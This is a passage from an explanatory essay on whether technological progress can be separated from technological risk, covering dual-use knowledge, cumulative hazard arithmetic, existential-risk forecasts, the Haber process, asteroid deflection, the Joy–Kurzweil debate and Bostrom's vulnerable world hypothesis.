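# Can technological progress be separated from technological risk?

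## The question and the terms it needs

DNA synthesis is the manufacture of genetic material to order. It lets vaccine developers start work on a new virus from its published genetic sequence, without waiting for a physical sample. A skilled laboratory could use the same equipment to rebuild a virus that no longer circulates, or to alter one so that it spreads more easily.

Specialists call a technology dual use when the same knowledge or tools serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Nuclear fission, for example, powers both reactors and bombs. The question is whether societies can have the benefits of such technologies without the dangers and, if they cannot, whether slower progress would leave them safer. Technological risk here means the chance of serious harm from possessing, developing or using a technology.

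Much of the literature concerns existential catastrophe, the worst case. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines this as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Few disasters would go that far. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the research, concludes that even a nuclear war would be unlikely to kill everyone directly. The literature focuses on the extreme case because humanity could not recover from it, but most of the reasoning below also applies to smaller disasters.

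### Three meanings of "separate"

Separation in knowledge would mean that scientists can gain useful knowledge without also gaining dangerous knowledge. This is often hard in virology. Vaccine designers can use research on which mutations help a virus infect human cells to decide what to target, but weapon-makers can use the same research to decide what to change.

Separation in order concerns when each technology arrives. A society that has disease surveillance and fast vaccines before virus engineering becomes cheap is safer than one that gets them in the reverse order, even if both end up with the same knowledge. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding or slowing all research together. A deliberate policy of this kind is called differential technology development.

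Separation in use starts once a technology exists. Laws, licences and inspections permit some uses and block others. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, prohibits biological weapons but not medical microbiology. Such controls can fail. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins point out that leading states have run large biological weapons programmes and could conceivably be running secret ones now. They add that falling costs and lower demands on skill may in future give catastrophic capabilities to small groups, which treaties between states do not directly bind.

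A person can deny separation in knowledge and accept the other two. A virologist may think it hopeless to divide the field into safe and dangerous halves, and still want governments to fund vaccines early and require DNA suppliers to check their orders. Proof that a discovery is dual use shows only that people have to manage the danger by some means other than choosing what to learn. It leaves open whether they can manage it.

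### How risk adds up over time

Whether slower progress would be safer depends on how a small yearly danger adds up. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time. If cumulative risk is X, the probability of survival is e^(−X), where e is about 2.718.

If the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year for 100 years, cumulative risk is 0.001 times 100, or 0.1. The survival probability is e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, so the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5 percent. This is slightly less than 10 percent because a catastrophe can occur in year 80, for example, only if none occurred in the previous 79 years.

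At the same rate, the probability of surviving 1,000 years is about 37 percent, and that of surviving 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. Any hazard rate that stays above some fixed level greater than zero, however low, makes catastrophe certain eventually. If the rate instead starts at 0.1 percent a year and halves every century, successive centuries add 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on to cumulative risk. The total never exceeds 0.2, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82 percent. The rate also has to fall fast enough. If it drops to a half of its first value in year 2, a third in year 3, a quarter in year 4 and so on, it keeps falling but its sum still grows without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's general condition is that long-run survival is possible only if cumulative risk is finite.

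This arithmetic matters to the dispute about speed because a higher hazard rate can produce a lower total if it lasts for less time. A society that spends 30 years at 0.2 percent a year and then reaches safety accumulates a total hazard of 0.06, while one that spends 100 years at 0.1 percent before reaching safety accumulates 0.1. So even if a technology raises the danger this decade, we cannot tell whether delaying it would help without knowing what comes afterwards and whether haste would itself change the danger.

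### State risk and transition risk

State risk builds up for as long as a society stays at a given level of technology. Transition risk, sometimes called step risk, comes from the move to a new technology. Living on a flood plain is an everyday example of state risk, since living there for ten years is roughly twice as dangerous as living there for five. An operation under general anaesthetic is a transition risk, because the danger comes from the operation itself. Delaying it for a year does not change the danger unless the surgeons use the year to improve or the patient gets weaker.

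*State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The entry gives an asteroid strike as an example of a state risk, because if we have no way to deflect asteroids, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's (2025) slides for *Existential Risk and Growth* give two examples of transition risk, which are a virology laboratory working at the frontier and building an AI system whose effects are immediate but unknown beforehand.

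State risk is a reason to quickly develop whatever technology would end it. Transition risk gives no general reason to hurry or to wait, because whether delay helps depends on what people would do with the extra time. Many technologies carry both risks. A new weapon, for example, poses a transition risk when it is first tested and a state risk during the decades it is kept on alert.

The forum entry makes the stronger claim that most existential risk comes from transitions. It argues that man-made risk is much larger than natural risk and tends to be transition risk. The first premise depends on estimates that vary widely in quality, and nuclear arsenals are a clear exception to the second.

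### Natural and man-made risk

The long record of human survival puts a limit on the risk of natural extinction. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural extinction risk had been 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so they treat higher rates as all but ruled out. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been about one in ten, which makes higher rates merely unlikely. Applying the one-in-ten standard to the 2 million years that the genus *Homo* has existed gives their best-known figure, a natural extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 a year. Over the same period, the one-in-a-million standard gives a looser bound of 1 in 140,000 a year.

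Only a species that survived can do the calculation, so a long record of survival might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this survivorship bias and found that in the simplest case it loosens the bounds by less than a factor of two. If the hazard were high, the people lucky enough to survive would usually have developed science early, so their record would be short. The bias becomes serious only if a species almost never develops science early in its history, which they considered implausible. The bounds also fit the extinction rates of other mammals and the frequency of large asteroid impacts.

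They hold only for dangers that have stayed constant or declined. The risk researcher Seth Baum, whom ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, objects that the 1 in 870,000 figure leaves out how old threats interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. The objection is fair, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern conditions would have to have multiplied the danger from a natural disease by between 14 and 870 for its extinction hazard to exceed 1 in 1,000 a year. Most of the risk would then be man-made.

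Man-made risk has no comparable record, but people have still estimated the total risk. The philosopher Toby Ord did so in *The Precipice* (2020), and Anders Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed specialists in 2008. A 2022 forecasting tournament brought together experts on particular threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports the results. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the average from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, as of March 2026. The last column of the table uses the formula above to convert each figure into an average yearly hazard. All the figures except the natural bound cover all causes together.

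| Estimate | Chance | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues) | below about 1 in 8,700 per century | below 1 in 870,000 |
| Extinction by 2100, median superforecaster (Forecasting Research Institute) | 1% | about 1 in 7,800 |
| Extinction or near-extinction by 2100, Metaculus (*The Economics of p(doom)*) | 5% | about 1 in 1,500 |
| Extinction by 2100, median expert (Forecasting Research Institute) | 6% | about 1 in 1,300 |
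| Existential catastrophe within a century, Ord's *The Precipice* | about 1 in 6 | about 1 in 550 |
| Extinction by 2100, survey of 2008 | 19% | about 1 in 440 |

Even the lowest of the all-cause figures is more than a hundred times the natural bound. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figures below the first row are judgements, and most of them depend heavily on the judge's view of AI. Ord's 1 in 6 includes 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human aims and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, but only about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. Among AI researchers, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) lists estimates of AI catastrophe from effectively zero, for Yann LeCun, to 99 percent, for Roman Yampolskiy.

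Ord said his figures show orders of magnitude, and that each could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a sympathetic commentary, found even that margin surprisingly narrow for such a topic. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that some of the figures are too high.

The tournament was an attempt to do better, but its results are discouraging. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives for sharing good arguments, left both camps about where they had started. Accuracy so far hasn't shown whom to believe either. When 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between participants' short-range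 accuracy and their beliefs about long-range risk. Wording also matters a great deal, at least outside the expert groups. Members of the public gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower when the organisers asked for odds, with examples of rare events, than when they asked for percentages.

The comparison between man-made and natural risk can be partly checked without forecasting the whole century. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues observe that if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the hazard that year was more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. Kennedy's figure was an impression, the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and 1962 was not a typical year. Still, quite modest assumptions are enough to put man-made risk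 above natural risk, so that conclusion is fairly secure. The size of the gap is less certain, and it matters because a policy that makes sense at a hazard of 1 in 550 a year may not be worthwhile at 1 in 7,800.

### How the question arose

In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people, published *The Limits to Growth*. The report used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution, and concluded that if existing trends continued, growth would reach the planet's limits within a century. It attributed the danger more to the scale of the whole economy than to any single invention. In *Risk Society* (1986), the German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that the politics of rich countries had come to center on hazards that modern industry itself creates, such as radiation and chemical pollution. People often cannot perceive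 these hazards, he argued, without the help of experts.

In the 1990s, the astronomer Carl Sagan described the present as a time of perils, in which humanity has gained the power to destroy itself but not yet the means or the wisdom to be safe from it. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom distinguished the dangers that would permanently end humanity's prospects, and argued that the gravest of them would come from technologies not yet invented. Sagan's description optimistically assumes that the perils will end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge Thorstad's complaint that writers have mostly asserted this without much defence. The assumption is important because, by the arithmetic above, a dangerous period that never ends leaves no chance of long-run survival at any speed of progress.

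### The four views

Of the four main positions in the present debate, one holds that useful and dangerous knowledge cannot be separated, so a society that wants cures must accept the possibility of weapons. Another holds that some technologies are dangerous enough to give up altogether, which is known as relinquishment. In 2024, for example, a group of biologists called for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life, which human immune systems might fail to stop. Bostrom illustrates the danger with an urn from which humanity keeps drawing inventions, one of which may destroy the civilisation that draws it.

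The third view is that progress is the main source of safety, because it brings vaccines, early warning and the wealth to pay for both. Economists have built growth models in which faster progress usually lowers cumulative risk. The last view is that protective technologies can come first if governments and funders choose what to speed up and what to delay. Some of these views can be combined. For example, someone may think dual use is unavoidable in the laboratory and still care a great deal about the order in which results arrive.

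These positions differ over matters of fact. Withholding a technology, or delaying it until the protection is ready, requires someone to recognise the danger before the work is done, whereas speeding up technology in general does not. The case for speed is strongest if most danger is state risk, and weaker if the danger lies in the steps themselves. It also depends on richer societies actually spending their wealth on safety. Every proposal for restraint faces the problem that rivals might gain by ignoring it.

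## The view that useful and dangerous knowledge come together

In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the atomic bomb, wrote that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs" among techniques. He thought the danger lay in technological power itself rather than in any one invention, and that the most useful techniques might also be the most destabilising. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who quotes the passage in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), has turned the idea into a more explicit argument.

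### Nielsen's argument

Nielsen set out the argument in *ASI existential risk* (2025) and returned to it, with more on biology, in *Which Future?* (2026). Both essays are mainly about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, but the argument applies to any science:

1. People who deeply understand how some part of the world works have the power to change it.
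2. That power is general. It works the same way whatever its user wants.
3. Deep understanding is therefore intrinsically dual use.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and it is one reason governments pay for science. Nielsen supports the second with the example of virus design. Doctors already use altered viruses to carry genes into patients' cells, as in Zolgensma, a treatment for the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy. To design viruses that evade the immune system without harming the patient, researchers have to learn what lets a virus evade immunity, what makes it spread and what makes it kill. Any version of that knowledge would also help a weapon-maker design a virus that evades immunity and kills.

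Nielsen compares gaining knowledge to learning to turn a dial. Someone who can turn it towards a better outcome can very often turn it towards a worse one. He concedes that this is only a heuristic and does not fit nuclear weapons, which depend on a runaway chain reaction rather than a gradual adjustment of something useful. For that case he cites the history of quantum mechanics, which led to semiconductors, modern materials and much of molecular biology, but also underpinned the bomb. The physicists of the 1920s could not have worked out only the part that led to the transistor, because the transistor and the bomb draw on the same theory.

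They also did not know where the theory would lead, which makes selective learning harder still. One of Nielsen's examples is an experiment with mousepox, a disease of mice related to smallpox. Australian researchers who were looking for a way to make mice infertile added a gene to the virus and accidentally produced a strain that could kill even vaccinated animals. They had no reason to avoid the experiment until they saw the result.

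Nielsen also doubts that people can fix the problem by building tools that reveal only safe knowledge. Understanding the world as deeply as possible is a clear goal, but the boundary between safe and dangerous truths depends on social agreement, and a national military will draw it differently from a company that has to satisfy customers. He therefore expects unrestricted tools to be easier to build than restricted ones. He applies this to AI, where he thinks even research on making systems obedient may bring dangerous capabilities sooner.

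### Ellul on inseparable effects

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul had argued more broadly in 1954, in the book translated as *The Technological Society*, that the parts of "technique" depend on one another so closely that nobody can keep some and discard others. *Technique and Control*, a recent study of his thought, defines technique as all the methods people use to achieve maximum efficiency in any field, so it includes office procedures and advertising as well as machines. Ellul also rejected the common view that a technique is neutral until someone puts it to a good or bad use, writing that in technique "use is inseparable from being".

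Nielsen's examples mostly involve bad intentions or laboratory accidents, while Ellul's involve people using a technique as its makers intended. In one, households install waste-disposal units in their kitchen sinks to save work, and the ground-up food pollutes the rivers. Towns then have to purify the water before anyone can drink it. The bacteria that break down the waste need large amounts of oxygen, which engineers have to find a way to supply. Ellul called this mixture of good and bad effects ambivalence. In *La noción de ambivalencia en Jacques Ellul*, Peralta (2022) relates it to the other characteristics Ellul ascribed to technique.

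Every important technique may have some bad effects, but people can probably remove some of those effects and keep the technique. Oil refiners took the lead out of petrol, for example, and people went on driving. Ellul would reply that each repair creates new problems, which require yet more technique. This is often true, but the new problems may be smaller than the old ones. A sewage works uses electricity and leaves sludge behind, but most people would still prefer it to an open sewer. Whether a series of repairs leaves people better off depends on the size of each effect, which Ellul's principle does not specify.

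Ellul also thought technique develops largely by its own logic, regardless of what anyone wants. *Technique and Control* is sympathetic to him but notes that he tends to play down the role of governments and companies. The American military, for example, paid for early computers to calculate the paths of artillery shells, and later for the network that became the internet. If identifiable organisations decide what to develop, they could sometimes decide differently.

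### Nitrogen fixation

Plants need nitrogen, which makes up about 78 percent of the air. But nitrogen atoms in the air cling together in pairs, and the bond is so strong that plants cannot break it. Nitrogen fixation means turning the gas into compounds that plants can use. Some bacteria do this naturally. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated an artificial method, which combines nitrogen with hydrogen at high pressure over a catalyst to make ammonia:

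N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, scaled the process up, and in 1913 the company opened a factory at Oppau to make fertiliser. The geographer Vaclav Smil estimated that by the end of the century about 40 percent of the world's people depended on the process for their food.

The strong bond that makes nitrogen hard to fix also helps explain why so many explosives contain it. When an explosive such as TNT detonates, its nitrogen atoms pair up again and release a great deal of energy. Chemists make TNT with nitric acid, which factories can make from ammonia. Before the First World War, Germany imported natural nitrates from Chile for fertilizer and explosives. When a British blockade cut off the supply, BASF built plants to turn its ammonia into nitric acid, which helped Germany keep fighting.

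Ammonium nitrate is both a common fertiliser and an ingredient of explosives. In 1995 Timothy McVeigh used it to blow up a government building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people. In 2020 about 2,750 tonnes of it accidentally exploded in a warehouse in the port of Beirut, killing more than 200.

Few historical cases support inseparability better than the Haber process. Haber could not have shown farmers' suppliers how to make ammonia while keeping the method from arms manufacturers, who already knew how to use ammonia. But explosives already existed, and the process removed a limit on their supply. Even that took additional factories and a government that wanted them. The two uses also become easier to separate after the ammonia is made. Farmers can use urea, another fertiliser made from ammonia, which is much harder to detonate. Manufacturers can mix ammonium nitrate with limestone to make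 it less explosive, and governments can restrict who buys the concentrated form. Such measures make bombers' work harder, although determined ones have found ways round them.

### The asteroid deflection dilemma

Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, argued that even asteroid deflection, whose whole purpose is protection, could create a greater danger than the one it removes.

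The most widely discussed method at the time was to explode nuclear devices just above an asteroid's surface. Each explosion would change the asteroid's speed very slightly, which over several years can be enough to make it miss the Earth. The same method could direct a harmless asteroid at the Earth. Sagan and Ostro accepted that this would be more difficult, but not by orders of magnitude. An asteroid called 1991 OA will come near the Earth's orbit in 2070, and they and two colleagues calculated that it could be made to hit the Earth with explosions totalling about 60 megatons, compared with about 50 for the largest nuclear bomb ever tested.

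The search for dangerous asteroids could also serve both defence and attack. In 1994, astronomers knew of about 100 Earth-crossing asteroids at least a kilometre across. Only about one of these a century would pass close enough for someone to divert it into the Earth. With a full catalogue of about 2,000, an attacker might need no more than a few years to find a suitable asteroid and send it into the Earth.

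Sagan and Ostro put the chance of a natural impact large enough to disrupt civilisation at one in a few thousand per century. They described the annual probability of a comparable catastrophe through misuse as "unknown but probably much higher". Comparing the two requires an annual figure for natural impacts. Elsewhere in the article they give odds of 5,000 to 1 for the twenty-first century, or about 1 in 500,000 a year. If the two catastrophes were equally severe, misuse would be the greater danger once its annual probability exceeded that. We can't show from data that it would, but the threshold is low for a system that several governments might control for centuries.

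Sagan and Ostro advised searching for asteroids first and building a deflection system later. A proposed survey called Spaceguard would find more than 95 percent of the asteroids at least a kilometre across within 30 years, for about $300 million. A threatening asteroid would probably be found decades before it arrived, leaving time to build the system. Building it in advance would therefore add very little protection, and it could be misused for as long as it existed. Comets from the outer solar system are an exception because they might give only a few months' warning, but Sagan and Ostro thought a defence against them was beyond the world's means.

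The search alone also reduces the problem. An older article in Scientific American projected that once astronomers had found 98 percent of the large objects near the Earth, a collision with one of the rest would happen only about once in five million years. Sagan and Ostro recognized that the technology for preventing collisions was also dangerous, but they did not conclude that the world had to accept both the protection and the danger. They thought it could get most of the protection by searching first and leaving the technology for later.

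Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, written for charitable donors, disputes the view that asteroid deflection is likely to be misused. A defender can push an asteroid in almost any direction as long as it misses the Earth, but an attacker has to hit a small target, which takes better tracking and repeated corrections. The asteroid would also take months or longer to arrive, and other countries could see it coming and push it away. A large one would devastate the attacker's own country as well. States able to build such a weapon could more easily use nuclear weapons, and a group that wanted to kill everyone would find biological weapons far cheaper.

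The point about aim is weaker than it looks. Sagan and Ostro thought the only prudent way to deflect an asteroid was to herd it with a series of small explosions, measuring its orbit after each one. A defender who could do that would already have much of what an attacker needs. The points about motive and cost are stronger, though Founders Pledge concedes that military bureaucracies sometimes develop weapons of mass destruction with little obvious use, as the Soviet Union did with some of its biological weapons. It also concedes that if people settle other planets, some of them could attack the Earth without endangering themselves. But for now, anyone able to turn an asteroid into a weapon has easier ways to cause the same destruction.

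### Dual use is not equal use

Both sides of the asteroid dispute accept that the harmful use exists, but they disagree about how easy and how attractive it is. Similarly, even if Nielsen's argument shows that all deep understanding can serve both good and bad ends, it would not show that it serves them equally, at the same cost or at the same time. Nielsen accepts this in a note to *Which Future?*, where he says that whether deeper understanding produces more good than harm is an empirical question about our universe.

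Nuclear weapons have remained out of reach for almost everyone, even though the physics is in university textbooks. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of them, once said he knew a way to make a bomb that was so simple he did not want to describe it. His remarks prompted at least two people to produce plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built such a bomb, probably because the necessary uranium or plutonium is scarce and governments guard it. Nielsen worries that the next dangerous discovery may not depend on a scarce material.

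Causing harm can also cost less than preventing it. Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fires, while one person can start a fire for free. He points out that no law of nature requires attack and defence to be equally difficult.

The danger also depends on timing, such as whether vaccines arrive before or after virus engineering becomes cheap. Nielsen gives the example of missiles, whose danger depends on whether several countries deploy them before or after an effective shield exists.

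Some technologies have almost no harmful use. Fire doors and flame-resistant wall linings slow fires and do little else. Aircraft safety engineering is similar. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years, partly because engineers learned from disasters. The Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, had a series of fatal mid-air break-ups in the 1950s. Its manufacturer then strengthened the pressurised cabin against metal fatigue, the slow cracking that repeated strain causes.

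Nielsen's point holds for aircraft, since an engineer who knows how to strengthen a cabin also knows how to weaken one. But making an aircraft unsafe was never difficult, so the knowledge helps a saboteur very little. By contrast, hardly anyone can now design a virus that spreads easily and evades vaccines, so research that shows how to do it would make a new kind of harm possible. It is therefore useful to ask how much easier a piece of knowledge makes it to cause harm.

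Protective technology can still help an aggressor indirectly. An army can line its tanks with fire-resistant material, and a state that plans to release a disease can vaccinate its own soldiers first. But the aggressor needs a separate weapon to do the damage, and the intended victims can often use the same protection.

The case for inseparability is strong for general understanding, such as how viruses evade immunity, and for general-purpose tools, such as chemical plants that can switch from making fertiliser to making explosives. It is weak for narrow protective devices such as fire doors, even though they depend on general science. Chemists who develop fire-resistant materials have to study how things burn, and the makers of incendiary weapons can use the same research. But a society that has this knowledge can still choose to build fire doors and not weapons.

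## The view that some technologies should be withheld

A society can choose protective technologies, such as fire doors, over weapons only if it can control what its members do with their knowledge. Supporters of restraint fear that some discoveries would let a handful of people kill on an enormous scale, and that laws against misuse would not stop all of them. They would rather withhold such technologies altogether. The best-known statement of this view is *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), by Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems.

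### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, by which he mainly meant machines that build things molecule by molecule. All three could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, an engineered virus or a self-copying machine can keep multiplying after its release. Joy also expected that attackers would need only knowledge to use these technologies, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Nuclear weapons, by contrast, had required scarce materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to be large.

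Joy rejected technical defences. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it might malfunction and attack the biosphere, much as Sagan and Ostro feared that a system for deflecting asteroids could become a weapon. He thought defences against engineered organisms and robots would also come too late and have side effects at least as dangerous as the original threat. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge and the building of certain machines.

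Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. In his account, the weapons would take enormous effort to create, but hostile states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the United States would be safer if it never developed them.

Joy knew that his own proposal would be harder to enforce. After 1945, governments could keep weapons research in national laboratories and detect nuclear tests by their radioactivity. By 2000, companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and civilian work looked much like military work. Inspectors would need access to businesses and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of ethics like the Hippocratic oath and to expose violations even if it damaged their careers.

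Some of his forecasts were wrong. He thought a breakthrough leading to molecular "assemblers" was quite likely within 20 years, but nobody has built one. His argument is stronger for biology, since viruses already copy themselves.

### The replies to Joy

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had helped to bring these dangers to Joy's attention. In his reply, *Promise and Peril* (2000), he still took them seriously but objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology results from a trend towards smaller components throughout industry, so a government could not cancel it like a single project. He added that abandoning biotechnology would deprive people with cancer of future treatments, and that a broad ban would drive research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on dangerous expertise.

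Kurzweil preferred what he called fine-grained relinquishment. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had proposed that nanotechnologists not make anything that could copy itself in the natural environment. Under another proposal, replicators would have to get their instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. Kurzweil admitted that this would not work for living organisms, because they carry their own instructions in their DNA.

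Joy and Kurzweil were closer than their articles suggested. Joy welcomed some genetic engineering, such as rice with added vitamin A, and Kurzweil said they disagreed only about how finely to separate the technologies to withhold from those to pursue. The warning about underground research is reasonable, but it assumes that secret groups could make progress without a large open field to learn from. If they depend on published research, a ban would slow them too.

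Kurzweil also had more faith in defences. He pointed out that computer viruses copy themselves, yet they did less than a tenth of 1 percent as much damage as computers and networks did good. He argued that fewer people would release a replicator that could kill, and that society would respond to it much more forcefully. The comparison is less comforting than he suggests. Security companies often study a computer virus after it has infected some machines and then send a fix to the rest. An engineered disease could kill the first people it infects, and a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software update.

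John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who worked with the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, thought Joy had overlooked society's influence on technology. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they compared him to forecasters in the 1950s who expected a nuclear power plant in every home and did not allow for the protesters, regulators and worried neighbours who helped greatly slow the growth of nuclear power. More recently, public opposition had quickly changed the prospects of genetically modified food. Brown and Duguid thought that warnings such as Joy's could help prevent the futures they described. In a later version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they agreed that self-replication was a profound challenge, but still thought that focusing only on technology made threats look too large and solutions too small.

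Social pressure works best on companies that need customers and permits. It has much less influence on terrorists or secret military programmes, and nuclear arsenals kept growing for decades while protesters held back nuclear power. Brown and Duguid were also too confident about the limits of computers. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from building a machine with the linguistic competence of a five-year-old, which is no longer true.

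### The urn of inventions

Bostrom stated this worry more precisely in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The EA Forum's reference entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* finds an early version in the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1945 speech to the House of Lords about the atomic bomb.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People can take balls out but cannot put them back. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far through luck rather than careful policy.

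To show what one might look like, he imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In the imagined history, a bomb needs no scarce uranium or plutonium, and anyone can make one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

Szilard could have asked other physicists not to publish related work. He would have persuaded few of them without giving his reason, but explaining it would have spread the secret. The government could have closed every physics department, but the physicists who lost their jobs would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. The authorities also could not have confiscated all the glass, metal and batteries in the world.

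The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means that at least 15 percent of the world's people die, or that world economic output falls by more than half for more than a decade. This threshold is far below an existential catastrophe, although 15 percent is more than twice the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined.

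The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have diverse motives. Many act mainly out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

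Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that threats of punishment cannot deter. In a world of 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000.

### Four ways to be vulnerable

"Easy nukes", the story of the glass and the battery, illustrates what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can carry it out. The danger depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how destructive it is. Civilisation would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, though terrorism would become much more dangerous. But if the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, one successful group would be enough to devastate civilisation.

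In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have strong incentives to cause the destruction. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers could be fairly sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack, partly because missile submarines were hard to find. He imagines a world where submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Whoever attacked first might then have escaped retaliation, so in a crisis each side would have feared waiting.

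A Type-2b vulnerability arises when many people each do a little damage. In the "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, and ordinary driving, farming and industry lead to 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about 3. No single person or country could cause the disaster, and hardly anyone gains by being the only one to stop.

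The last kind, Type-0, requires no bad motives or conflict. Physicists might run an experiment that seems safe and accidentally turn the Earth into "strange matter", a hypothetical form of matter that converts whatever it touches into more of itself. Analysts consider this extraordinarily unlikely, but experts have made serious mistakes about new technology. Scientists predicted that the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would produce an explosion of about 6 megatons. It produced 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Scientists had earlier calculated, correctly, that the first atomic explosion in 1945 would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom suggests we were lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not in this one.

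### Why restricting technology is not enough

Bostrom considers four remedies, which are to restrict technology, change people's motives, police them far more effectively, and govern the world more effectively.

Stopping technological development completely would require people almost everywhere to stop inventing. He considers that unrealistic, and thinks that if it did happen, the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

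He does favour giving up particular lines of work. One is using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make nuclear power slightly cheaper but bomb material easier to produce. He also suggests having a few closely monitored companies supply DNA to order, rather than letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. This is close to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment.

But nobody can withhold technologies selectively without some idea of which ones are dangerous. In the simple version of the urn, nobody can predict a ball's colour before drawing it. Bostrom therefore has to give the balls different textures, which provide clues to their colour. Even with good clues, someone else may discover what one group has agreed not to pursue. Slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones can provide more time, but that is not enough if attack remains easier than defence even after both are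 fully developed.

Changing motives has a similar limit. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only about 5 or 10 percent, because we don't know whether devastating civilisation would take one destructive person or thousands. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall in each of several tenfold ranges, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100. Halving the residual shifts it by about 0.3 of a range, so if the uncertainty covers three to six ranges, the change matters in about 5 to 10 percent of cases. Better motives would help more with a first strike, where the preferences of a few governments could decide the outcome.

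Other common safeguards also leave gaps. The threat of being caught does not deter an attacker who is willing to die. Governments can guard uranium, but not ingredients that are already in every home.

### Policing and global governance

Bostrom thinks the remaining remedies could provide general protection. To prevent "easy nukes" from being used, a state would have to notice and stop anyone who began preparing an attack. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" fitted with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI software analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name deliberately. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

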